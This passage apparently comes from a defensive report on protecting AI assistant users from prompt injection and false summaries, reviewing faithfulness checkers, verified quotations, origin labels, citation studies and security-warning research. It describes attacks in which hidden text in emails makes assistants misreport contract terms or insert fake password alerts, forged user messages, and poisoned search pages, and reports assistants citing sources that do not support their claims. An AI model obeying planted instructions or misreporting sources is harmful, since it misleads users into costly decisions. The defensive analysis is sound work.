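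Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Take a permitted text, such as "The terms are unchanged", and a forbidden one, such as the explanation of tax fraud. Some code exchanges the two, so that the harmless sentence stands for the explanation, and the user may have told the model to use that code. Since the filter can't rule this out, it has to forbid the harmless sentence as well. This contradicts the assumption that the sentence was permitted, so the filter must permit everything or forbid everything.

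In practice, an attacker would more likely use ordinary encryption, because designing a code like this one requires knowing which texts the filter permits. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that models don't always carry out such transformations correctly.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Ines. The stated concern of the conference version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), is malicious users, who want the forbidden content and know how to decode it. Ines has no secret code, and the summary misleads her because she reads it as plain English. Glukhov and colleagues also say that their strict result about outputs does not cover methods that combine several sources of information. A faithfulness check is one such method, since it combines the answer with the letter.

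Their paper's second result is based on Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what computer programs compute. The result applies to a filter that has to judge what a program in the model's output would do, so it doesn't cover a summary of a renewal letter. But in both cases, whether a text is acceptable can depend on something outside it, which is the user's code in the paper's result and the letter in Ines's case.

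Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that see both the prompt and the answer. They prove that for every language model, another model can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, messages that nobody can open without a certain amount of computation. It also relies on a specially constructed malicious model and a measure of harm that the filter can't access. An ordinary assistant that misreports a price after reading a hidden line is a much easier case. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, and comparing "unchanged" with a stated price rise should be fairly easy.

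### How accurate faithfulness checkers are

Even so, current checkers make many mistakes. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, tests them on 29,320 claims, each with a source document and a human label. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does any filter that sees only the answer when it is tested on Ines's two identical summaries.

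The best scores are just under 80%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system that consults up to three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. They sell the system, but they have released its individual predictions so that others can check the score. The best published competitor scored 79.45%, effectively a tie. Much smaller checkers come close. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes one that scored 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for the older MiniCheck-7B.

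The averages hide large differences between kinds of text, as these results for GauntletScore show.

| Material | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 datasets | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| News articles, summaries of several sentences | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| News articles, one-sentence summaries | 64.9% | 85.0% |
| Meetings | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| Wikipedia claims and their cited sources | 71.2% | 92.7% |

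The second row is closest to Ines's case, because the summaries there are mostly right but may contain one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 on its own. The small sample makes these rates uncertain. GPT-4o and o3-mini got their lowest scores on the same dataset in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025).

Accuracy can fall further on specialised material. On scientific claims, *ThinknCheck* reports 64.7% accuracy for its own model and 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, which is no better than guessing. *FISCAL* (2025) tested MiniCheck-7B on financial text, which is more like a supplier's contract, and reports accuracy of 58.6% to 71.7% across three datasets. Training the model on financial examples raised this to 62.6% to 86.7%, with the best result on the study's own data.

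A faithfulness checker has an advantage over an injection classifier, because false statements in summaries are much more common than attacks. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 tests by the company Vectara, in which the latest models of four leading AI companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a given text. If 100 out of 1,000 summaries contain an unsupported statement, a checker with the rates in the second row would catch about 58 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 accurate ones. More than half of its flags would be correct, compared with about 1% for the injection classifier in the earlier example. The checker also doesn't have to determine whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake caused the false statement.

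Simple rules don't easily improve these results. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, but it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The rule would have had nothing to compare in Ines's summary, which contains no numbers.

These scores come from fixed collections of claims, so they don't show how the checkers would perform against an attacker who adapts. *ThinknCheck* reports that in an experiment with a different training method, the model tended to approve claims that reused the document's phrasing. An attacker might exploit such a tendency by making the assistant use the letter's words in a false sentence, such as "The renewal terms for the next two years are unchanged."

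### Summarising with and without the hidden text

An application could also write two summaries, one from the complete file and one from only the visible text, and compare them. If the wholesaler's hidden line has changed the answer, the two summaries should differ on the price.

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, made a similar comparison with 282 web pages, half clean and half with injections hidden from visitors. They had two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT, summarize the pages, then measured how similar in meaning the summaries of the clean and injected versions were. The average similarity was about 0.70 for each model, where 1 means the closest match, but the injections succeeded on only about 29% of pages with Llama and 16% with Gemma.

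Much of the difference between the summaries was therefore probably ordinary variation in wording. Verma and Yadav don't report how similar two summaries of the same clean page would be, which a developer would need to know to set a threshold. Their study is also small, and some of its counts are inconsistent.

A similarity score could miss Ines's case, because "The terms are unchanged" and "The terms have changed" share most of their words. Comparing individual claims would work better. But an application that can write a summary from the visible text alone can show Ines that summary. The summary that includes hidden text is then mainly useful for alerting the provider to a sender who hides instructions. If the instruction is visible, both summaries may contain the same false statement.

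### Consulting a record that the sender can't edit

When the wholesaler lies openly, the assistant needs another source. Ines has last year's signed contract, which lists a price of £14, and the wholesaler's current price list shows £16.50, so the price has changed, whatever the wholesaler wrote in the letter. The price list also comes from the wholesaler, but it has to be accurate if the wholesaler wants to charge the new price.

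*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* suggests checking claims against external records, asking the user, or using cryptography to prove who sent a message. Each method can verify only some claims. Public records wouldn't help with a private contract like Ines's. GauntletScore normally searches the web and public records, but Hobbs and Hinson turned this off for the benchmark, so their results don't show how much the searches help.

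The application also has to get the contract from Ines's own files, not from the email. In one experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, an attack program repeatedly rewrote emails to make an assistant send a reply that its user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The wholesaler could paste a fake copy of last year's contract below its letter, with the price already at £16.50.

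### Limiting what a false answer can cause

OpenAI argues that developers should expect some manipulation to succeed and limit its consequences. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company doesn't rely on the worker to spot every lie. Its systems cap the size of refunds and flag possible phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the AI agent's position should have, and building those into the system.

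If Ines's assistant also managed her contracts, the application could stop it from accepting new terms or archiving a renewal letter until she had opened the original. This rule works even when the assistant misses the change entirely.

Ines herself is harder to protect because the summary harms her by persuading her to do nothing, so there is no action to block. Her accounting software could hold any invoice priced above the signed contract, which would stop the first bill in January. But by then the deadline for objecting would have passed, and she might be bound to the new price for two years. A reminder would be more useful if she set it when she first signed the contract, to appear in early November and tell her to read the renewal terms in the original letter. It would appear whatever the assistant told her about the letter.

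## Showing sources, quotes and the origin of each passage

Ines might have caught the false summary herself if her assistant had shown her the source sentence for "The terms are unchanged". She would have seen either the hidden line, which no honest supplier would write, or a sentence announcing a new price. Many assistants already show sources in some form, but some forms protect the reader much better than others.

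The model often generates links and footnotes the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so it can cite a page that doesn't exist or doesn't support the answer. With a verified quotation, the model only selects a passage, and ordinary software copies the words from the source. An origin label, such as a border with the sender's address, shows the user who supplied a piece of text, but not whether the text supports any claim. An application can combine these designs.

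### How software verifies a quotation

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, gives a short example. A developer supplies a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and asks what color the grass and the sky are. The software divides the document into sentences, the smallest units Claude can cite. Claude writes its answer and indicates, in a fixed format, which sentences support each part. The software converts these indications into positions in the document and copies the text from there.

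Character positions are numbered from 0. The first sentence and the space after it fill positions 0 to 19, so the citation starts at 0 and ends at 20, the first position after the passage. The second sentence runs from 20 to 36. If the document is a string *D*, the quotation is *D*[*i*:*j*], the characters from *i* up to but not including *j*. Claude influences which passage appears but doesn't generate the quoted text, so it can't misquote it.

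According to a May 2026 version of the documentation, these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The guarantee covers the existence of the cited passage, but Claude can still cite one that doesn't support the claim. Some claims may have no citation, and Anthropic tells developers who extract values from a document to check that each value has one, because the interface doesn't ensure it. The feature can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text.

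A developer without such a feature can let the model write the quotation and then search the source for those exact words. Before searching, the software should standardise spaces, line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. If the search finds the words, the application keeps the quotation marks and records the position; otherwise, it removes or flags the quotation.

Exact matching is a weak check for short quotations. The words "the terms are unchanged" occur in the sentence "We cannot promise that the terms are unchanged", so a misleading quotation would pass. Showing the whole sentence solves this problem, although the sentences around it may also matter.

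### The fake password alert in each design

Suppose the email behind 0DIN's false password alert came from offers@parcel.example. The table shows how the end of the summary might look in each design. The address and phone number are invented.

| Design | End of the summary | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| No source | "Security alert: your Gmail password has been compromised. Call 0808 157 0166." | Nothing; the alert appears to come from Google |
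| Citation written by the model | The same alert, with a link called "Google Account Help" | Only after opening the link, that the page doesn't mention this alert |
| Verified quotation | The same alert, with the sentence from the email that tells Gemini to add it | That the alert comes from the email, and that the sender was giving Gemini orders |
| Origin label | The same alert in a box headed "From an email sent by offers@parcel.example" | That a stranger is reporting a problem with the user's Google account |

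A citation written by the model could make the alert more convincing. The planted text can determine the link as well as the alert, and a link to a genuine Google page would look official to anyone who doesn't open it.

The verified quotation works well here partly by luck. In 0DIN's email, the order to Gemini and the start of the warning were in the same sentence, so quoting that sentence would show both. If they had been in separate sentences, the software might have quoted only the warning, and the user would have had to notice that it came from the email. If the application removes hidden text first, the model has no passage to cite. The application can then report that it found no source in the email, or remove the alert.

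Before adding origin labels, a developer has to decide what counts as third-party text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) offers a strict definition for web pages, under which a region is user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. The time shown on a post counts as user-generated, because the person posting chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it doesn't. The definition is part of a system that keeps untrusted text away from an AI agent's most privileged model but lets prices, dates and ratings through because they can't express an injected instruction. Labels meant for people would have to cover these as well, since a false price can mislead a reader.

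By this definition, an email summary consists almost entirely of third-party material, so the simplest accurate label would cover the whole panel. It wouldn't separate the false alert from the rest of the summary, but it would make clear that neither is a message from Google. Figueroa proposes that providers set quoted material apart, and advises companies to teach their staff that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts. The same warning could appear in a fixed line on the panel, where users would see it as they read the summary.

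The attacker must not be able to write the label. Email senders choose their own display names, so if a label shows only that name, an attacker can make it "From Google Security". The same problem can arise with Anthropic's feature, which returns the document's title with each citation. If the developer uses an email's subject line as the title, the sender decides how the source appears. A label should show the full address, preferably after the mail system has confirmed that the message came from that domain. The renderer also has to draw labels in a way that the model's text can't reproduce. Otherwise the planted instruction could make the model print a heading such as "Verified by Google" above the alert.

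### How often citations support the claim

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

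The 31% also includes answers without any citations, so it is not the share of citations that were wrong. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name them without linking to them. The raters worked for organisations that want AI companies to link to them more prominently, so they were not neutral.

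Some of the errors depend little on judgment, though. Three of the assistants produced links to pages that didn't exist, some of them supposedly on the broadcasters' own sites. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

The study also suggests how much exact matching would help, since 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant errors in those quotations. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Exact matching would have caught this and two other quotations in the same answer that the BBC couldn't find anywhere. It would have missed an error reported by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, in which ChatGPT gave a Ukrainian minister's words correctly but attributed them to President Zelensky.

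In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer research reports. They gave 130 research questions to an agent that ran on 14 models. For each citation, software checked whether the link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Facts supported |
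|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opened a link from GPT-5.4 would nearly always find a working page on the right subject, but that page would support the claim less than half the time. A quick glance at the source would therefore be falsely reassuring. To check the claim, the reader would have to find the relevant passage, which a verified quotation would already have shown.

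The last column may be too pessimistic. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been meant for only some of them. The judge also counted doubtful cases as unsupported, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. But these choices seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the last two columns.

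Onweller and colleagues found that an agent's citations became less accurate as it did more research. When they raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic at least 92% of the time. An assistant that summarises a single email is closer to the 2-call end of the range.

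*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looks at where such errors arise in three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, it attributes 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the main agent, which coordinates the others. Most of those errors involved citations. Checking only the agents that collect the material would therefore miss many errors.

Other measurements are higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from a framework that measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with web search. It also cites a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, in which the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. These studies used different questions and scoring rules, so their figures don't show whether assistants are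 improving. The EBU's figures for the BBC's own questions allow a more direct comparison. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% in six months, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

Even accurate citations don't show all the pages an assistant's search found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations in which ChatGPT's searches returned about 1.2 million web addresses. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of them, while Claude cited 19.9% of its results, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. An instruction injected into an uncited page could still change the answer, although an assistant may not read every page its search returns. To trace an attack, an investigator would need the application's record of everything the model received.

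### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* measured how often people click links in Google results, using browsing records that 900 American adults had agreed to share. The records contained 68,879 different Google searches from March 2025, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

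Pew reran the searches in April to find out which produced a summary, so it may have misclassified some. It also collected at most three sources per summary and looked only at the next page each person visited. The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries discourage clicking, because searches phrased as questions produce more summaries and may need fewer clicks anyway.

The 1% figure describes everyday searches, in which people often have little reason to doubt the answer. Someone who reads that their password has been stolen might be more likely to check the source, or might call the phone number straight away. Pew's data can't show which is more common.

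In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Answers with citations showed them as numbers, and participants could hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 participants did it at least once. An address can reveal an obviously wrong source, but the reader has to open the page to check whether it supports the claim.

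### Whether wrong citations raise trust

Ding and colleagues randomly assigned 303 people to get answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when the answers had citations, but five citations did not raise trust more than one did. They trusted random citations less than valid ones.

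When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference is not statistically significant, so irrelevant citations seem to lose their effect once people examine them. But people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, which would also explain the lower rating. The main comparison between zero, one and five citations also treats about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

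*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people trust wrong citations. In its preregistered experiment, 4,927 people representative of American adults read Google AI Overviews about subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some answers had reference links, which the researchers had made either valid or invalid, for example by breaking or inventing them. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones.

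The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. Links significantly raised trust in answers about jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police and inflation, but not about the other six subjects, including vaccines. The answers were the same whether the links were valid or not, so the experiment shows that people may not notice bad references. It doesn't test whether bad references make people believe a false answer that they would otherwise have rejected.

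Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. When there were sources, people relied more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both.

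The two experiments gave people different tasks. Kim and colleagues generated sources with real assistants and asked participants to find the right answer, which gave participants a reason to use the sources. Li and Aral asked participants how credible an answer seemed, mostly on complicated policy questions that a quick look at a web page wouldn't settle. The results suggest that sources help people who use them to check something specific, and may just make an answer look better to everyone else.

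Kim and colleagues also found that when an AI's answer came with sources, an explanation or both, participants were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is fine if the sources are reliable. But an attacker who planted a false answer may also have written its source, and checking that source could then strengthen the user's belief in the answer.

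### When the source is real and the statement is false

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examines attacks that exploit data voids, which are search topics with so little reliable material that a single planted page can dominate the results. The study covers 56 such topics and includes 149 answers in which an assistant cited or used an attacker-controlled page. In 73.2% of these answers, the assistant gave no warning about that content. The rest included a caution, such as "unverified" or a note that the source was not official. Users who asked in a neutral tone were the least likely to get a warning.

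A citation to the planted page would pass every test described so far, because the link works, the page is on topic and it contains the claim. A verified quotation would reproduce the attacker's sentence exactly. An origin label would name the right website, but this helps only a user who knows that the site is unreliable. For the fake airline support pages, a label could show that the phone number came from a site other than the airline's, but not that a scammer answers it.

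Answers based on honest sources can also mislead. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Even an exact quotation from that article would be almost 20 years out of date, but showing the publication date beside it would let the reader notice. In another case from the EBU study, Perplexity repeated an opinion from a satirical column as fact. A label with the broadcaster's name would have made this worse, because the broadcaster is normally trustworthy.

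Provenance can still make such errors easier to investigate. If Ines's wholesaler lies openly in the letter, a quotation shows her which sentence to compare with the signed contract. A faithfulness check can also compare the claim with that short passage instead of the whole letter.

### The case for labels, and their costs

The fake alerts looked like the assistant's own words, and Permiso pointed out that the attacker's links in ChatGPT had no origin label. Such a label addresses the problem directly. If the application labels the whole panel, the label appears on both honest and deceptive summaries, so the application doesn't have to detect an injected instruction and an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

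Labelling individual passages is harder because a model may combine two emails in one sentence or reword a planted claim until it no longer resembles the original. Anthropic's feature divides an answer into blocks of text, each with its own citations, which is a good starting point for developers. But a block without citations may be the model's own comment, an invention or a supported statement that the model failed to cite, so it would be a mistake to present such text as the assistant's own and therefore safe.

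Labels and quotations also take up space. The typical AI summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. Adding a 20-word quotation for each of three sources would nearly double the summary's length, and many people would probably skip the quotations. The EBU warns that long lists of sources can also overwhelm users while making an answer seem better than it is. For example, Perplexity ended one answer about an earthquake with 19 links but referred to only three of them in the text.

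To save space, an application could show quotations by default only where a mistake could do serious harm, such as beside a phone number, payment request, deadline or security alert, and show the others when the user taps a sentence. Ines's reassuring summary wouldn't trigger this rule, so for contracts and invoices the application could always show the passages about prices and deadlines.

Marking text can also reduce trust where it is deserved. Li and Aral tested colored highlighting that showed how certain the AI was of each passage. The highlighting made people trust the answers less, even when it marked some passages green for high certainty, and people spent less time evaluating highlighted answers. Labels that show a passage's origin may not have the same effect, but developers shouldn't assume that more information will make people read more carefully.

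There appears to be no published user study of origin labels in assistant answers, at least among preprints since January 2025. The closest is *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which studied how source information affects people's judgment of faulty arguments. It found that source labels can encourage snap judgments, and it warns that malicious actors could manipulate labels on social media. But participants liked having no label least.

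A direct test would give people an inbox with many honest summaries and a few false alerts. Some participants would see plain summaries, while others would also see verified quotations or origin labels. Researchers could count how many people called the number in a false alert. They would also need to count how many ignored a genuine request, such as a plumber's request to call back, because every outside email would have the same label.

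## Warning banners, and what research on security warnings shows

A warning appears only when the application has detected a problem, so users are more likely to notice it than an origin label, which would appear on every answer. Google and OpenAI both show such warnings, but they give users different choices.

### What Gemini and ChatGPT tell the user

If someone asks Gemini about several emails or files and only some look suspicious, Gemini shows the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". If all of them look suspicious, or the conversation itself contains an attempted injection, it shows "A security risk was identified and blocked". Google gives both wordings on a help page for administrators.

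Suppose a user asks for a digest of 20 emails and Gemini leaves one out. The user learns from the notice that the digest is incomplete for security reasons, but not which email is missing, who sent it or what Gemini found in it. The missing email could be the building manager's message with the hidden line about cake, or a genuine invoice that a classifier misjudged. The notice about a blocked risk is even vaguer, because the same sentence covers both malicious emails and malicious instructions in the conversation.

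Google doesn't mention any option to include the excluded content anyway. Users can open the original emails, and can send feedback if they think Gemini made a mistake. Google also advises them to heed Gmail's warnings, avoid links from untrustworthy sources and be careful with files from unknown senders. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* gives similar advice about shared chats and about web apps that strangers have made with Gemini. This is sensible advice about incoming material, but it doesn't help users recognise a false sentence in an answer.

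ChatGPT's dialog for unverified links, described earlier, is titled "Check this link is safe". It warns that the link may share conversation data and lets the user copy the link or open it.

This warning is more informative than Gemini's notices because it describes a possible harm and lets the user inspect the address. But the user has to work out which part of the address might contain private data, and both options lead towards the link. In its January post, OpenAI recommends leaving a doubtful link closed and asking ChatGPT for another source or a summary, but it doesn't describe a button for either in the dialog.

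### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that don't

The best-known evidence on whether people heed security warnings comes from web browsers and phones, and the main studies are 8 to 18 years old. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for a supposed study of online shopping. Participants bought one cheap item from Amazon and one from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop, then asked the participant to check that the order was confirmed. Those who clicked the link saw one of three browser warnings, except for the control group, who saw none.

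| Warning | How it appeared | Participants | Entered details on a phishing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | A dialog over a dimmed page, with a choice to leave or continue | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | A full-page warning in place of the site, with the same choice | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | A small box with no choice, while the page stayed usable | 10 | 9 |
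| None | | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning protected people no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and participants who were already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten missed it at least once for this reason.

Internet Explorer's active warning did worse than Firefox's, probably because it looked too familiar. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen their warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and Internet Explorer used a similar page for faulty security certificates. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those". Another thought the danger couldn't be very serious if the browser still offered a way to proceed. However, the groups were small and based on the browser participants already used, so differences between the people could explain some of the gap.

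Two participants stayed safe without reading the warning because closing it also closed the page. They returned to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times, before concluding that the site was broken.

The most worrying result for deceptive answers is that many people who heeded the warnings still believed the fraudulent email. The warnings stopped them from giving away a password, but about a third of them (32%) believed that leaving the fake site would cancel their order. When Egelman and colleagues asked 25 participants where the fraudulent links had come from, only three realised that the sender had no connection with Amazon or eBay. In the case of Ines's renewal letter, she loses money by believing the false summary.

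### Millions of warnings in ordinary use

People may behave differently in a laboratory, where they feel safe or want to finish the task. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this problem by analysing 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during normal browsing in the spring and summer of 2013. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning.

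| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with a secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm a website's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set up the server badly. The malware and phishing warnings came from Google's Safe Browsing list, which Akhawe and Felt describe as having a negligible false positive rate. People therefore heeded the accurate warnings much more often than the ones that were frequently false alarms.

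The two browsers' SSL figures are hard to compare. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who left one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have continued past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked more sites completely, including some important ones where people might have been more cautious. The Firefox figure comes from test versions of the browser, and all the data come from people who shared their usage statistics.

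Chrome users' responses to different SSL errors fit the idea of warning fatigue. Users continued past the most common error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. They also continued past the common error more quickly. About half of those decisions took 1.7 seconds or less, compared with 2.7 seconds or less for expired certificates.

Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and none opened the technical details in Firefox's. If Gemini's users behave similarly, very few will read the help article that Google links to from Gemini's notifications, so anything they need to know has to be in the notification itself.

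### Changing the design instead of the words

Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced its technical vocabulary with simpler language and tested the new text in short surveys with 7,537 responses. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might lead to malware or to a hacker reading the email. The share who chose the right answer rose from 37.7% with the old text to 49.2% with the new text, which is about what guessing between the two answers would produce.

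They also tended to overestimate the danger. When the warning was about a bank's website, 18% of the people who read the new text correctly chose bank statements as the information at risk. Another 65% thought a hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

The new layout worked far better than the new text. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the option to continue behind a link labelled "Advanced". In a field experiment with test versions of Chrome, users heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time, the new text in the old layout 32.1% of the time, and the new text in the new layout 58.3% of the time. After Google released the new design to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

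People can therefore make safer choices without understanding the danger any better. This is useful when the safe choice is the same for everyone, such as leaving a website, but less so when the user has to decide whether a statement in an email is true.

Hiding the unsafe option may also make some people give up on the browser. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* lists keeping users from switching browsers as one goal of its redesign, alongside keeping them away from unsafe sites. Assistants have a similar problem if a user who gets no answer in Outlook tries Teams instead.

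### How quickly people stop noticing

People pay less attention to a warning as they see it repeatedly. This decline, called habituation, can begin almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, held attention better.

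*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer experiment, in which researchers scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Every day, participants saw 40 security warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others gained a symbol or a red background, shook, or zoomed in. Attention fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week. It fell less for the changing warnings than for the fixed ones.

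Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment, because people don't normally see 160 warnings a day or view them in a scanner. They built an Android app store and told 102 students that it belonged to someone else. On each of 15 weekdays, the students chose three apps to install and review. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone or sell their browsing data, and had checked with a short quiz that they knew these rules.

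At the start, both groups rejected forbidden apps 87% of the time. After three weeks, students who saw fixed warnings rejected them 55% of the time, and those whose warnings changed did so 76% of the time. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of those warnings listed a forbidden permission, so frequent false alarms can't explain the decline. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, as people also learn when they ignore most real warnings.

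*The Fog of Warnings*, which covers two field experiments and an fMRI study, describes how people who are used to ignoring routine notifications also start to ignore security warnings. This may happen even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different or work differently reduced the effect. Users are therefore more likely to ignore Gemini's security notices if they resemble the tips and disclaimers that assistants routinely display.

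These results also suggest a problem with the banners that many employers' mail systems put on every email from outside the company. The banner looks the same each time, doesn't interrupt the reader and usually appears on a harmless message. An employee might see it dozens of times before receiving a suspicious one.

### Testing the two products against the research

The studies support interrupting people rarely. Gemini's notices don't require a decision, so some users will probably miss them, just as users missed Internet Explorer's passive warning. Missing Gemini's notice does less harm, because Gemini has already excluded the suspicious email. The user gets an incomplete digest but isn't exposed to the planted instruction.

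Google doesn't say how often the notices appear. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless emails, like the hypothetical classifier described earlier, someone who asks for a 50-email digest every working day would see a notice about twice a week, nearly always because of a harmless email. Anyone who knows the user's address could trigger more notices by sending crude injections that Gemini will detect. Combining repeated notices about the same sender could limit the effect.

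OpenAI avoids some interruptions by having ChatGPT try another website when it can't verify a link. This is a good solution because it spares the user a difficult question. When the dialog does appear, many of the links will probably be harmless pages that OpenAI's crawler has never recorded, so the dialog resembles an SSL warning more than a phishing warning, and users might often click through it. OpenAI doesn't publish how often they do.

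A warning should also name the threat. Gemini could show this warning: "One email from parcel.example was left out because it contains hidden instructions for AI assistants." The user could then find the email and treat the rest of it with suspicion. As with origin labels, the notice should leave out the subject line and display name, because an attacker could use them to put a phone number inside Google's own warning. The part of the address before the @ sign could also contain a short message. A domain name could too, but the attacker would have to register it first.

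ChatGPT's dialog already describes the threat in general terms. It could also highlight any part of the URL that matches something in the conversation. In the earlier example, Marta would see her own email address highlighted in a link that was supposed to lead to a map. A simple text comparison would miss the email address if the attacker had encoded it, so the dialog shouldn't present a link without highlights as safe.

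The third rule is to make the safe choice the easiest one. Gemini does this by leaving suspicious content out unless the user opens the original. ChatGPT's dialog could show "Find another source" as a bright button, and the option to open the link as plain text below it. Copying the link is not much safer than opening it, because pasting it into a browser sends the same data.

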